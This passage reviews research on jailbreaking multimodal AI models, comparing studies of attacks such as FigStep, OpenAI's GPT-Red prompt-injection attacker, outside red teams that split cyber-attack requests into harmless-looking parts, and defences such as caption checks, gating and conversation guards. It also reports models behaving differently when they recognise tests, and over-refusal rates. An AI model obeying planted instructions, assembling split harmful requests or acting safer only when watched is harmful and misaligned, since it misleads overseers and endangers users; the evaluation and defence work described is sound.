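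Claude Sonnet 4.5 also served as both judge and target in the tests of MM-Plan, the automated attacker that plans whole conversations. Zhang, Ge and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with the consensus of nine people on 400 conversations, half of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the target. The judge matched the consensus 92.3% of the time on whether a reply violated safety rules and 88.5% of the time on whether it provided usable harmful instructions. The people agreed with about 94% of the safety violations the judge flagged, and the judge found about 90% of those they identified.

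These errors nearly cancel out. If the shares of false alarms and missed violations were the same for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured success rate of 46.3% on that model would correspond to a true rate of about 48%. The calculation is rough because the study doesn't report the judge's errors separately for each target model.

The researchers also compared the judge with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, which agreed with it on 97.8% to 99.0% of verdicts. They present this as evidence that the results don't depend on the choice of judge. That seems right for these four judges, but their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is correct. The models agreed with each other more often than the main judge agreed with people, which suggests that the models make many of the same mistakes.

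Human reviewers can correct a detector's mistakes only in the replies they see. In the MIRAGE study by You, Hooi and colleagues, people checked only the replies that a toxicity detector scored at 0.5 or above out of 1. Suppose 60 of 100 replies are harmful and the detector flags 40 of them, along with 10 harmless ones. Reviewers can remove the 10 false alarms, but the study will report a success rate of 40% instead of 60% because they never see the 20 harmful replies that the detector missed.

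This procedure can also distort comparisons between attacks, because an attack that produces insults will have more of its successes counted than one that produces calm instructions. People could review a random sample of the unflagged replies to estimate how many successes the detector missed.

### Why FigStep scored 1% in one study and 24% in another

Chen and colleagues found that FigStep succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in about 1% of cases, compared with 24.4% in the MM-Plan study. Chance can't explain the gap, since the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0% to 2% and 20% to 29%. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, for the three target models that both studies tested.

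| Target model | Direct request, Chen | FigStep, Chen | Direct request, MM-Plan study | FigStep, MM-Plan study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 0 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 8.4 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3 | 13 | 11.9 | 33.1 |

The requests probably explain much of the difference. StrongREJECT's requests state the harmful aim in words, and all three models refused nearly all of them. The MM-Plan study used VE-Safety, whose questions become harmful only with a technical picture, and the models answered these more often even without an attack. On 30 HarmBench requests that also involve pictures, the same researchers measured success rates against Claude Sonnet 4.5 of 10.0% for direct requests and 16.7% for FigStep, a difference of two requests.

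The images also differed. In Chen and colleagues' version, the printed request was the only image. A VE-Safety reply counted as a success only if its instructions drew on the technical picture, so the models presumably received that picture too. In describing their FigStep tests, the MM-Plan researchers don't specify how they combined the picture with the printed text. If they sent both, they tested text in an image together with a task-relevant picture, which is a different attack from Chen and colleagues'.

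The judges also applied different standards. Chen and colleagues' judge combined ratings for specificity and convincingness, while the MM-Plan judge required a full answer with usable details from the picture. The MM-Plan standard sounds stricter, so the written criteria don't obviously explain MM-Plan's higher success rate. But the judges may have applied their criteria differently in practice, and neither study scored its replies with the other's judge.

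Finally, Chen and colleagues reached Claude Sonnet 4.5 through Anthropic's own service, while Zhang, Ge and colleagues used Amazon Bedrock. The two services' filters could have blocked different requests. Chen and colleagues examined blocked requests in their experiments with surrounding pictures but not in their FigStep results, so it is unknown how much any difference in filtering contributed.

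In both studies, the three models rank in the same order, with FigStep succeeding most often on Qwen3-VL-8B and least often on GPT-4o. Such rankings may carry over between studies better than the rates do, although three models are too few to establish this. The rates can't show whether FigStep is a minor or a serious problem for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in general. Readers also can't rank the attacks by comparing FigStep's 24.4% with CS-DJ's 32% from Chen and colleagues' study. Those figures differ by about 8 points, but the gap on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 31 points within Chen and colleagues' study, which used the same requests and judge for both attacks. Different numbers of tries can distort comparisons between studies further.

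To separate the causes, researchers could send both sets of requests through both services and have both judges score every reply. Comparing the judges' scores on the same replies would isolate the effect of their scoring standards, and comparing the services on the same requests would isolate the effect of the filters. Any remaining difference would come from the requests and their images.

Researchers could do much of the judge comparison without new queries if they shared the replies from their studies, but the replies may contain harmful instructions. Chen and colleagues' public archive contains the judge's score for each request but not the text of the reply. A separate, restricted archive contains full replies, but only for the first 20 requests in each condition.

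## How developers and outside evaluators test multimodal models

Developers test their models for safety before release and usually publish some of the results in a system card, which describes the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Outside organisations also test models, some under contract before release and others through the public service afterwards. Two of the most detailed accounts from 2026, Anthropic's system cards and OpenAI's paper on its automated attacker, deal mainly with text.

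### Harm tests in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) covers one model under two names. Fable 5.1 is for general use, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is only for approved users. In the single-turn tests, Anthropic sends the model harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages and reports the share of replies that don't help with the harm (roughly 100% minus the attack success rate). It also sends harmless requests on the same subjects to measure over-refusal. The table gives both results in per cent.

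| Model | Harmless replies, API | Harmless replies, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67 | 99.53 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34 | 98.54 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67 | 99.20 | 0.59 | 1.54 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94 | 99.54 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without system instructions through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses. On claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, the model receives the company's instructions. These cut the rate of harmful replies from 5.33% to 0.47% but slightly increased over-refusal. A company that builds on the API without similar instructions or its own filters should expect a rate closer to 5.33%. Both sets of tests leave out some safeguards that Anthropic uses in production, such as real-time monitoring.

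Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API comes from requests about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give practical details to reduce harm. Anthropic grades these replies strictly, so it counted many as failures even when they discouraged drug use.

For the multi-turn tests, experts describe a user's persona, goals and tactics, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays that user. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout the conversation. A new test on influence operations has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, in which the user gradually reveals a deceptive aim. Conversations from the same scenario are similar, so the 160 provide less information than 160 unrelated ones would.

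Fable 5.1 did about as well in conversations as its predecessor, Mythos 5. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported better results in conversations about biological weapons but worse results on surveillance and influence operations, changes that a single average could have hidden.

The Fable 5.1 card doesn't mention pictures in its description of these tests. According to its table of contents, the capabilities chapter has a section on multimodal tasks, but the safeguards chapter does not. Agents that operate a computer, usually by reading screenshots, have separate safety tests. Anthropic may test harmful requests with pictures without listing the results separately, but these scores don't show how the model would handle FigStep or the technical drawings in VE-Safety. In *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic lists vision among the improvements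 in its November models. Separate safety results for pictures would show whether the improvement in vision also made the models more vulnerable to picture attacks.

### Outside testers who divided the task

Anthropic also hires outside red teams. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on publicly known software flaws, and sent more than 6,500 requests. It reported 11 possible successes, one of which turned out to be something Anthropic allows.

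In the other ten attempts, the testers divided the work into requests that looked defensive or educational, and never showed the model the target or the overall aim. The safeguards blocked requests that did state the aim. Six of these attempts produced no working attack. The other four did, but only because a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps.

This is the same problem as in multi-turn attacks, where a user splits a request into parts and asks about each separately. In one of the four successful cases, the testers also spread the requests over new conversations, so a guard that checked each full conversation would still have received only part of the plan. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results unaided. If so, Fable 5.1 contributed little, but confirming this would require giving a weaker model the same tasks and the same amount of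 human help, without Fable 5.1.

Another company, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker in chat conversations to try 100 harmful requests and 100 dual-use requests, which could serve good or bad purposes. The attacker obtained useful information for two of the dual-use requests and none of the harmful ones. Even with no successes in 100 harmful requests, the true success rate on similar requests could be as high as about 3%.

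Anthropic's automated attacker can send the model up to 400 messages per task. It finds out when the safeguards block a message, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. This simulates a persistent user fairly realistically. Fable 5.1 resisted it about as well as Fable 5 did. All these exercises appear in the card's cybersecurity chapter, and their descriptions don't mention attacks that use images.

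### How OpenAI trains GPT-Red

OpenAI's automated red teamer, GPT-Red, learns by attacking other models. It focuses mainly on prompt injection, in which an input contains instructions that conflict with those of the developer or the user. The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, while the attacker in an indirect prompt injection is a third party who plants instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page. For example, a user might ask an assistant to add up the prices in a photo of a grocery receipt on which someone has printed an instruction to order onion soup. The assistant should ignore that instruction and give the total.

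The July 2026 paper *GPT-Red* describes a training method called self-play, in which an attacker and several defender models improve by competing:

1. The system chooses a task, a defender and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert material, such as one search result.
2. GPT-Red receives a goal, drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it in light of the response.
3. Automated checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider could not control. These earn no reward.
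4. The system inserts the final attack, and the defender continues with its task.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the original task.
6. Training updates both models.

The defender must complete its task because otherwise it could learn to resist every attack by doing nothing. In early runs with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, a problem called mode collapse that also affects other automated red teamers. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different weaknesses.

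OpenAI also found that, for the same number of queries, an attacker that could study each response and revise its attack succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts, especially with many queries. In IDEATOR's tests on MiniGPT-4, revision had offered little advantage over new attempts. OpenAI used a much stronger target, and its tasks involved conflicting instructions instead of harmful requests, so either difference could explain the contrast.

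### What GPT-Red's results cover

In some training tasks, GPT-Red must use OpenAI's image generator to make a picture and submit it as its attack. The picture may appear in part of a web page that the defender reads as a screenshot, or among search results. If it replaces a real document, it must keep the facts the defender needs for the task. In one example, GPT-Red produced a realistic coffee-shop receipt with a planted web address. Software could transcribe that address, so the picture is closer to a wrapper image than to a basis image.

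GPT-Red is also trained to produce jailbreaks, both in single messages and in conversations. Its reward is higher the closer the defender's reply comes to the most harmful answer possible. The system rejects attacks that already contain the harmful content and only ask for a superficial change, such as a translation, because the reply would give the user nothing new.

*GPT-Red* gives no separate success rate for pictures. It also acknowledges that the model was trained less on multimodal tasks, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks of harmful-content rules. Its main results are therefore weak evidence about jailbreaks that combine pictures with conversation.

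In scenarios from a 2025 red-teaming competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red found far more successful prompt injection attacks than human red teamers had. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate against this model was below 4%. The share of attacks that failed when planted text imitated the model's own reasoning rose from 5.2% on GPT-5.1 to 95.9% on GPT-5.6. Against especially strong attacks and unfamiliar kinds of tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks in every category and 89% in the best one.

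These figures could overstate the improvement. GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and most of the tests, so GPT-5.6 may have become better at resisting GPT-Red in particular. The attacks that people wrote for the competition all failed against GPT-5.6, but this is only a partial check because those people were attacking older models and could not adapt to this one. A stronger test would give human red teamers, or another organisation's automated attacker, the same access to GPT-5.6 that GPT-Red had.

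### The same prompts on two generations of models

Developers often change their tests between releases, which makes progress hard to measure. A fixed set of prompts avoids this problem. For one such set, 26 professional red teamers wrote 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half are text only. The other half combine text with a picture, and each has a text-only equivalent. Testers sent all the prompts to four models and later to four successors. People who didn't know which model had written a reply rated how harmful it was, and the two rounds produced 82,256 ratings.

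The table gives attack success rates in per cent, first for prompts with pictures and then for text alone.

| Earlier model, later model | Earlier: pictures / text | Later: pictures / text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 6.7 / 4.3 | 27.4 / 26.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 3 / under 3 | 19 / 20 |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 72 / 63 | 50 / 60 |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 36 / 32 | 35.4 / 33.5 |

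By these figures, the GPT and Claude models became more vulnerable, although Claude remained the safest family. Pixtral, from the French company Mistral, improved but remained the least safe, and Qwen changed little. Different people rated the two rounds (17 in the first and 12 in the second), but stricter rating in the second probably doesn't explain the increases, because it would probably have raised the rates for every family, and Pixtral's fell. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused outright much less often than their predecessors, which suggests a real change in behaviour. Fewer refusals can be an improvement if the earlier models were refusing harmless requests, but the set contains no harmless requests, so it can't be used to check this.

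The comparison between pictures and text is less reliable because the published numbers conflict. According to the accompanying analysis, text worked better than pictures on the earlier models, with an average success rate of 35% compared with 31%. But in the individual rates, pictures worked better on GPT-4o, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus. The analysis also reports a 4% fall in the success of text prompts from GPT-4o to GPT-5, whereas the individual rates rise from 4.3% to 26.2%. Swapped labels may explain the conflicts. The numbers for the later models are consistent, with almost no difference between pictures and text except on Pixtral Large, where text worked better. Each prompt was a single message, so none of these results apply to conversations.

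### Standard tests and deliberate attacks

In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much jailbreaks reduce safety by giving five models standard safety tests and adversarial tests. Only the adversarial tests included deliberate jailbreaks. The table gives the percentage of safe replies.

| Model | Text, standard | Text, adversarial | Pictures, standard | Pictures, adversarial |
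|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | 54.3 | 92.1 | 97.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1 | 41.2 | 82.5 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2 | 33.4 | 83.3 | 78.9 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1 | 31.4 | 72.0 | 58.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6 | 46.4 | 68.0 | 68.3 |

Under attack with text, every model's safe rate fell by 20 to 51 percentage points. With pictures, safe rates fell by 4 to 13 points on three models, barely changed on Grok 4.1 Fast and rose by 5 points on GPT-5.2. The abstract states that every model became substantially less safe under both kinds of attack, but this is true only of text.

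The difference probably comes from the attacks. For text, Ma and colleagues applied 30 attack methods to 100 harmful requests, and the methods that adapted over several turns were among the most effective. For images, they used 8,138 prompts from three existing collections, because generating adaptive image attacks was too slow and unstable. Prompts from a published collection can't be adapted after a refusal, and developers may already have trained their models on them.

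Ma and colleagues nevertheless think it reasonable to expect GPT-5.2 to resist adaptive image attacks as well, but the evidence for this is weak. For 94% of the harmful requests in the text tests, at least one of the 30 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.2. MM-Plan, whose planner was trained against the target model, also succeeded against the older GPT-5 far more often than direct requests did.

Results for pictures also varied widely between the collections that make up the averages. On 2,738 prompts from the harder part of IDEATOR's benchmark, GPT-5.2 replied safely 98.5% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL about 61%, and Doubao 1.8 only 42%. GPT-5.2 was also close to 100% on the other two collections, but the other four models did better on MM-SafetyBench, which dates from 2023, than on average.

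One of the standard tests contains 167 cases in which the picture and the text are harmless separately but unsafe together. The models' safe rates ranged from 87% to 98%, which Ma and colleagues take as a sign that models handle such combinations comparatively well. But Qwen3Guard, which judged the replies, is a guard model for text and could miss replies that are dangerous only alongside the picture.

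In the text attacks, the same judge classified 80.8% of GPT-5.2's replies as refusals but only 54.3% as safe, so it must have counted at least 26.5% as both refusals and unsafe. A model can refuse a request and still supply harmful details, as Fable 5.1 sometimes did with questions about drugs. But the overlap is strangely large, so people should check a sample of these replies before relying on the 54.3% figure.

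### How refusals changed a ranking of image generators

Ma and colleagues also tested two image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, with 100 jailbreak prompts in each of three categories. The table gives the percentage results for GenBreak, the stronger of two attacks.

| Category | Nano Banana Pro: refused / harmful / safe picture | Seedream 4.5: refused / harmful / safe picture |
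|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 2 / 25 / 73 | 58 / 12 / 30 |
| Violence and gore | 10 / 25 / 65 | 57 / 19 / 24 |
| Hate | 43 / 33 / 24 | 11 / 84 / 5 |

In the published ranking, Nano Banana Pro scores 54% and Seedream 4.5 scores 19.7%. Each score is the average share of safe pictures, so a refusal lowers it as much as a harmful picture does. If refusals count as safe, as they do in the tests of the other models, the scores are 72.3% and 61.7%. Seedream 4.5 produced fewer harmful pictures of nudity and violence than Nano Banana Pro. Its main weakness was hateful content, which a developer could easily miss by looking only at the overall score.

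### Tests based on public rules, and public bodies

Safety tests usually rely on categories of harm chosen by developers or researchers. Ma and colleagues also based tests on three public documents: the EU AI Act, the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, and the principles of Singapore's financial regulator. An AI system divided each document into rules and wrote questions to check whether a model followed them. On average, GPT-5.2 followed the rules in 90.2% of cases and Grok 4.1 Fast in 46.0%.

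Anyone can compare such a test with the published rule behind it, which is an advantage over tests based on a company's private policy. However, the five models received these questions only as text, and several of the rules concern recognising faces or inferring sensitive traits from people's appearance. A user would most naturally break those rules by uploading a photograph, so the text tests may miss the most likely violations.

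Public bodies and non-profit groups do some of the outside testing. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card for Anthropic's November models, has sections on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and by METR, an independent evaluator. The institute's tests appear under alignment (whether the model pursues aims its developers didn't intend) and METR's under capabilities. Neither set appears under the model's handling of harmful requests. The institute also publishes Inspect, a free software framework that other testers can use to run evaluations.

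### What public reports leave out

Neither *GPT-Red* nor Ma and colleagues report a success rate for jailbreak conversations that include pictures. Anthropic divides its multi-turn scores for Fable 5.1 by area of risk, not by type of input. Benchmarks such as SafeMT and MTMCS-Bench test models in conversations that include pictures, so developers could publish comparable figures for their own models.

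The most useful format would be a small table of jailbreak success rates for the same harmful aims in four forms: one message or several, with or without a picture. It would show whether a new release had become easier to jailbreak in one form while improving on average. The samples would need to be fairly large because success rates on the best models are low. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 8%, a tester would need about 1,050 independent requests in each form. Fewer might be enough if the tester compared the results request by request.

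Public reports also rarely establish how far test scores apply to ordinary use. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and they may behave more safely as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by the LessWrong contributor cheema, examines Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated behavioural audit, a judge concluded from the model's internal activity that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

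As cheema points out, the system card gives little or no estimate of how test awareness changes the model's behaviour. The audit differs from the harmful-request tests, so the 43% may not apply to them. Picture benchmarks could be particularly easy to recognise, since ordinary users seldom send a forbidden request printed on a plain background. Testers could check this by placing the same requests in realistic photographs and documents, then comparing refusal rates and signs of test awareness with those for the plain images.

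## Defences that judge the image, the text and the conversation together

When an attacker divides a request between a picture and several messages, a check's effectiveness depends on how much of the exchange it reads and when it runs. The table lists the expected strengths and weaknesses of each kind of check, inferred from how the attacks work.

| What the check reads | When it runs | Should catch | Likely to miss |
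|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the image, with the request | Before the reply | Printed requests and recognisable scenes | Details that the description leaves out |
| The image and the request together | Before the reply | A harmless-looking request that points at harmful content | Aims revealed in earlier turns |
| The whole conversation, with its images | Before or after the reply | Gradual escalation and divided requests | Requests spread over separate conversations |
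| The model's internal activity | During the reply | Harm that the model recognises late | Harm that the model never recognises |
| The finished reply | After the reply | Openly harmful text, however the user obtained it | Text that is harmful only beside the image or the earlier turns |

A system that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so a low rate alone is not enough to recommend a defence. How often it refuses harmless requests and how much delay it adds also matter.

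### Turning the image into text

The simplest defence is to describe the image in words, so that the model can apply the refusals it learned from text. Zhu and colleagues tested this on MM-SafetyBench by replacing each picture with a detailed description written by InternVL3-78B. Every open model they compared except Llama-3.2-90B-Vision gave safer answers to the text version. Some of the improvement could have come from descriptions that omitted details a harmful answer needed.

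A developer can add such a description to the system instructions or give it to a separate model. In *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) propose the second option, in which a text-only model such as Llama 3.1 judges the request, with or without a caption, before the vision-language model answers. They chose a text model because they consider its safeguards more reliable, and they report that this method refuses fewer harmless requests than earlier defences.

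Captions can repeat an image's hateful claims, as Qwen2-VL's did when Guo and colleagues gave it a neutral instruction to describe some hateful memes. Checking captions one at a time would do little against MIRAGE, the attack by You and colleagues that shows a setting, a character and an action in separate turns. The check would need all three captions and the text to identify the request. Caption checks can also miss basis images whose topic is hard to recognise.

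### Why simple defences score so well

Guo and colleagues call it a "safety paradox" that vision-language models seem both easy to attack and easy to defend. They compared published results for two simple defences. One fine-tunes the model on VLGuard, a set of harmful and harmless requests with pictures, and the other, AdaShield, adds defensive instructions to the prompt. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, before and after each defence.

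| Defence | Target model | FigStep | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard fine-tuning | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 90.4 → 0.0 | 87.5 → 0.9 (VLGuard, harmful requests with safe pictures) |
| VLGuard fine-tuning | MiniGPT-v2 | 93.6 → 0.0 | 88.2 → 6.3 (same test) |
| AdaShield | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 70.5 → 10.5 | 75.8 → 15.2 (MM-SafetyBench) |
| AdaShield | CogVLM | 85.2 → 0.0 | 83.6 → 1.4 (MM-SafetyBench) |

FigStep's wrapper images all look much alike, so a model can learn to refuse them without learning to judge what a picture and a request mean together. Guo and colleagues also tested the defended models on harmless requests, asking them to describe safe pictures and to answer questions rewritten to remove the harm. The models refused often in both tests. The picture test is the better evidence, because some of the rewritten questions made no sense without their original pictures.

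Tang and colleagues found the same problem with AdaShield, which raised the share of harmless requests that models refused from 0.5% to 29.4% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 11.9% to 75.9% on MiniGPTv2-7B and from 1.4% to 26.2% on Qwen2-VL-7B.

The method used to judge replies can also make a defence look better than it is. Many studies count a reply as safe if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Guo and colleagues found that this method agreed with Llama Guard, a guard model, about as often as expected by chance. They then told models to apologise after answering each question. This alone produced good safety scores for InternVL2, a model that follows instructions well, although an apology at the end doesn't remove any harmful content before it.

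Results for a single defence can therefore differ greatly between studies. In the published results above, AdaShield cut FigStep's success rate on LLaVA-1.5-13B to 10.5%. Tang and colleagues found almost no effect on the 7B version, where the rate fell from 79.7% to 78.9%. In the *COMIC* experiments, with AdaShield in place, FigStep succeeded against LLaVA-1.5 in 7.2% of cases. Differences in model size, AdaShield variant and judge could all contribute to the gap.

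Unlike a separate check, safety training on pictures adds no step when the model answers. More recent results support including the kinds of input that attackers use in this training. In the Omni-SafetyBench experiments, extra training that included pictures reduced harmful replies to printed text in pictures much more than training on text alone did. Fine-tuning on the attacks that ARMs found also helped, but the tests didn't measure refusals of harmless requests, a measurement that VLGuard's results show is necessary.

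### Working out what a request refers to

Suppose a user photographs a noticeboard covered in leaflets, one of which is the forbidden onion soup recipe, and asks the model to translate the leaflet at the bottom left. The request and most of the picture are harmless, so a filter that gives the whole input one score may miss the recipe.

*COMIC*, a paper from August 2026, presents a gate of the same name that first identifies what the user is pointing at:

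1. Fixed rules identify the requested operation, such as translating or summarising, and the kind of target, such as highlighted text or an object.
2. Text-recognition software and an object detector list the regions of the picture that could be the target.
3. The gate scores how well each region matches the request and keeps the best five.
4. It estimates the risk of applying the operation to each of those regions.
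5. It forwards the request to the model only if the highest risk is low and the evidence is reliable.

If rᵢ is the estimated risk for region i and q is the quality of the evidence, the gate forwards the request only when

max(r₁, …, r₅) < τₛ and q ≥ τ_q

where τₛ and τ_q are fixed thresholds. In the noticeboard example, the gate would block the request even if it couldn't tell which of two leaflets the user meant, as long as one was the recipe. It would also block the request if the photo were too blurred to read.

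The gate needs no training, although the researchers set its thresholds on separate data. They tested it on four older open models. The table shows each measure before and after adding the gate. MM-Vet tests general ability with harmless questions about pictures, and higher scores are better.

| Target model | FigStep success rate | MM-Vet score | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 14.68% → 0.08% | 37.3 → 37.5 | 3.48 → 3.72 |
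| LLaVA-1.5 | 58.58% → 0.08% | 30.3 → 32.1 | 3.52 → 3.76 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 11.95% → 0.09% | 20.0 → 24.9 | 10.38 → 11.03 |
| Qwen-VL | 24.01% → 0.11% | 40.5 → 40.6 | 1.91 → 2.16 |

The delay is small, at 6% to 13% of the original time. The other figures need more caution. The FigStep test had 500 requests, and 0.08% of 500 is less than half a request, so the rates can't be simple counts of successes. MiniGPT-4's MM-Vet score also rose by almost five points with the gate, which shouldn't happen because the gate either forwards a request unchanged or blocks it. The researchers may have measured its scores with and without the gate under different conditions.

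They give no refusal rate for harmless requests, and MM-Vet is a poor substitute. A better test would use blurred photographs, crowded screenshots and harmless text about sensitive subjects, where the gate is most likely to block a legitimate user.

On 150 more varied attacks from JailBreakV-28K, between 2.7% and 3.2% still succeeded against COMIC. Immune, a defence that steers the model's choice of words as it writes, did slightly better on the two LLaVA models, but the difference on each was less than one request in 150. Immune added about 1.4 seconds per request on those models, while COMIC added 0.24 seconds.

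*COMIC* acknowledges that the gate can't recover a target that its text recognition or object detection misses, and that it isn't designed for harm spread over several harmless regions. The second limit probably applies to many basis images. If a user asks where the red door in a maze leads, the gate could find the door, but the forbidden solution depends on all the walls. The gate also reads only the current picture and message, so it would miss an aim that the user stated earlier.

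### Reading the whole conversation

In *LLaVAShield*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model to read a complete conversation, including its pictures. It rates the user and the assistant separately, names the rules each broke and explains its decision. Separate ratings matter because an assistant that refuses a harmful request should be rated safe, even though the user who made the request over several turns should be rated unsafe.

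The training data began with 756 unsafe conversations, which an automated attacker had produced by targeting GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and 2,000 safe ones from an existing collection. The researchers added 1,728 altered versions. In some, they replaced the assistant's harmful replies with acceptable ones. In others, they removed the rule that the conversation had broken and relabelled the conversation as safe. They trained on 4,045 of the total 4,484 conversations, which took about three hours on eight graphics processors.

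The table gives the share of unsafe cases that each model found in 330 test conversations.

| Guard | Unsafe user side | Unsafe assistant side |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVAShield | 92% | 88% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8% | 17% |

LLaVAShield raised no false alarms about users in this test, but neither did most of the general-purpose models. The safe conversations were probably easy to recognise, since they came from a different source and no attacker model had written them. The same automated attacker produced the unsafe conversations in both the training and test data. It often produced several conversations for one harmful aim, so the same aims may appear in both sets.

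LLaVAShield's results were less favourable on a different dataset, VLGuard's test set. It found 98.7% of the unsafe cases, compared with 76.8% for GPT-5-mini. But its published precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged about 35% of the safe cases, while GPT-5-mini flagged about 2%. The test used single requests rather than conversations, so the false-alarm rate may differ in the guard's intended use.

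Huang and colleagues also tested whether LLaVAShield follows changes to the rules. They took 50 conversations that both LLaVAShield and GPT-5-mini had flagged, and removed the rules those conversations had broken from the instructions. LLaVAShield then accepted all 50, while GPT-5-mini still flagged the user's side in 30% of them and the assistant's side in 34%. This ability is useful to companies with different policies, although LLaVAShield had trained on examples of exactly this kind. The paper doesn't report how much delay LLaVAShield adds.

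The moderator that Zhu and colleagues built for SafeMT warns the target model instead of blocking the conversation. It reads the conversation and the image, predicts the harmful question behind them and chooses a risk category. It then adds the predicted aim and a matching safety rule to the target model's instructions. This addresses a weakness that MTMCS-Bench found, where models could identify a harmful aim when asked about it but still helped with the follow-up questions.

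The researchers made the moderator by fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B on 7,000 SafeMT examples, and tested it on another 1,000. Training and experiments took one to two days on eight large GPUs. The moderator lowered attack success rates on most of the open models and did better than LlavaGuard, a guard trained on single questions and answers. LLaVA-NeXT improved little until the researchers also fine-tuned it to follow instructions better.

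Some of the gain probably comes from disclaimers. SafeMT's judge requires them in financial, legal and health advice, and the moderator reminds the model to add them. They make replies safer by the benchmark's definition but do little when a user asks for help with a crime.

The larger concern is over-refusal. Every training example included a harmful question for the moderator to predict, so it never learned to report that a conversation was harmless. Zhu and colleagues note that the two Llama 3.2 models became especially prone to refuse, but they tested only harmful conversations, so they did not measure the effect on ordinary users. They also did not measure the delay from running a second model before each reply.

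### Interrupting a harmful reply

Tang and colleagues designed the Safety Reminder to make a model recognise harm earlier in its reply. The reminder is a set of four learned vectors that take the place of words in the model's input. After every 16 tokens, a simple classifier checks the model's internal activity. If it estimates at least a 90% chance of harm, the system inserts the reminder into the unfinished reply, and the model continues from there.

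In the soup example, the model might begin by telling the cook to slice the onions. The classifier detects a problem, the system inserts the reminder, and the model declines to give the rest of the recipe. A user watching the reply as it appears would still have seen the first few words.

The researchers trained a separate reminder for each model on 227 jailbreak examples and 1,000 harmless ones. Training minimised

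L = Lₘ + αL_b + βL_c

where Lₘ is low when the model refuses after a harmful opening, L_b is low when it continues normally after a harmless one, and L_c is low when the classifier tells the two apart. The constants α and β set the weight of the last two terms. Without L_b, FigStep never succeeded on LLaVA-1.5-7B, but the model's MM-Vet score fell to 28.7, compared with 31.0 for the full method and 31.4 with no defence.

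The table shows results before and after adding the reminder. The first column of results is an average over FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and a set of harmful typed requests paired with harmless pictures. The second covers pictures whose pixels an attacker has altered.

| Target model | Attack success, three benchmarks | Attack success, altered pictures | Harmless requests refused | Tokens per second |
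|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 76.1% → 3.2% | 94.2% → 3.6% | 0.5% → 1.8% | 62.7 → 55.9 |
| MiniGPTv2-7B | 18.2% → 0.3% | 91.7% → 5.4% | 11.9% → 14.7% | 103.3 → 94.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 19.9% → 0.7% | 95.4% → 7.9% | 1.4% → 4.6% | 104.5 → 95.3 |

This is the best-documented trade-off among these defences. Replies became about 10% slower, and refusals of harmless requests rose by 1 to 3 percentage points, a much smaller rise than with AdaShield. Qwen2-VL-7B's score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, also fell from 59.0 to 55.8.

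Tang and colleagues also trained a fixed prompt placed at the start of the user's request. It did about as well as the reminder on the three benchmarks, but altered pictures still succeeded in 61.8% of cases on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 53.0% on Qwen2-VL-7B. Such pictures push the model to agree at the start of its reply, which may be why intervening after that point works better.

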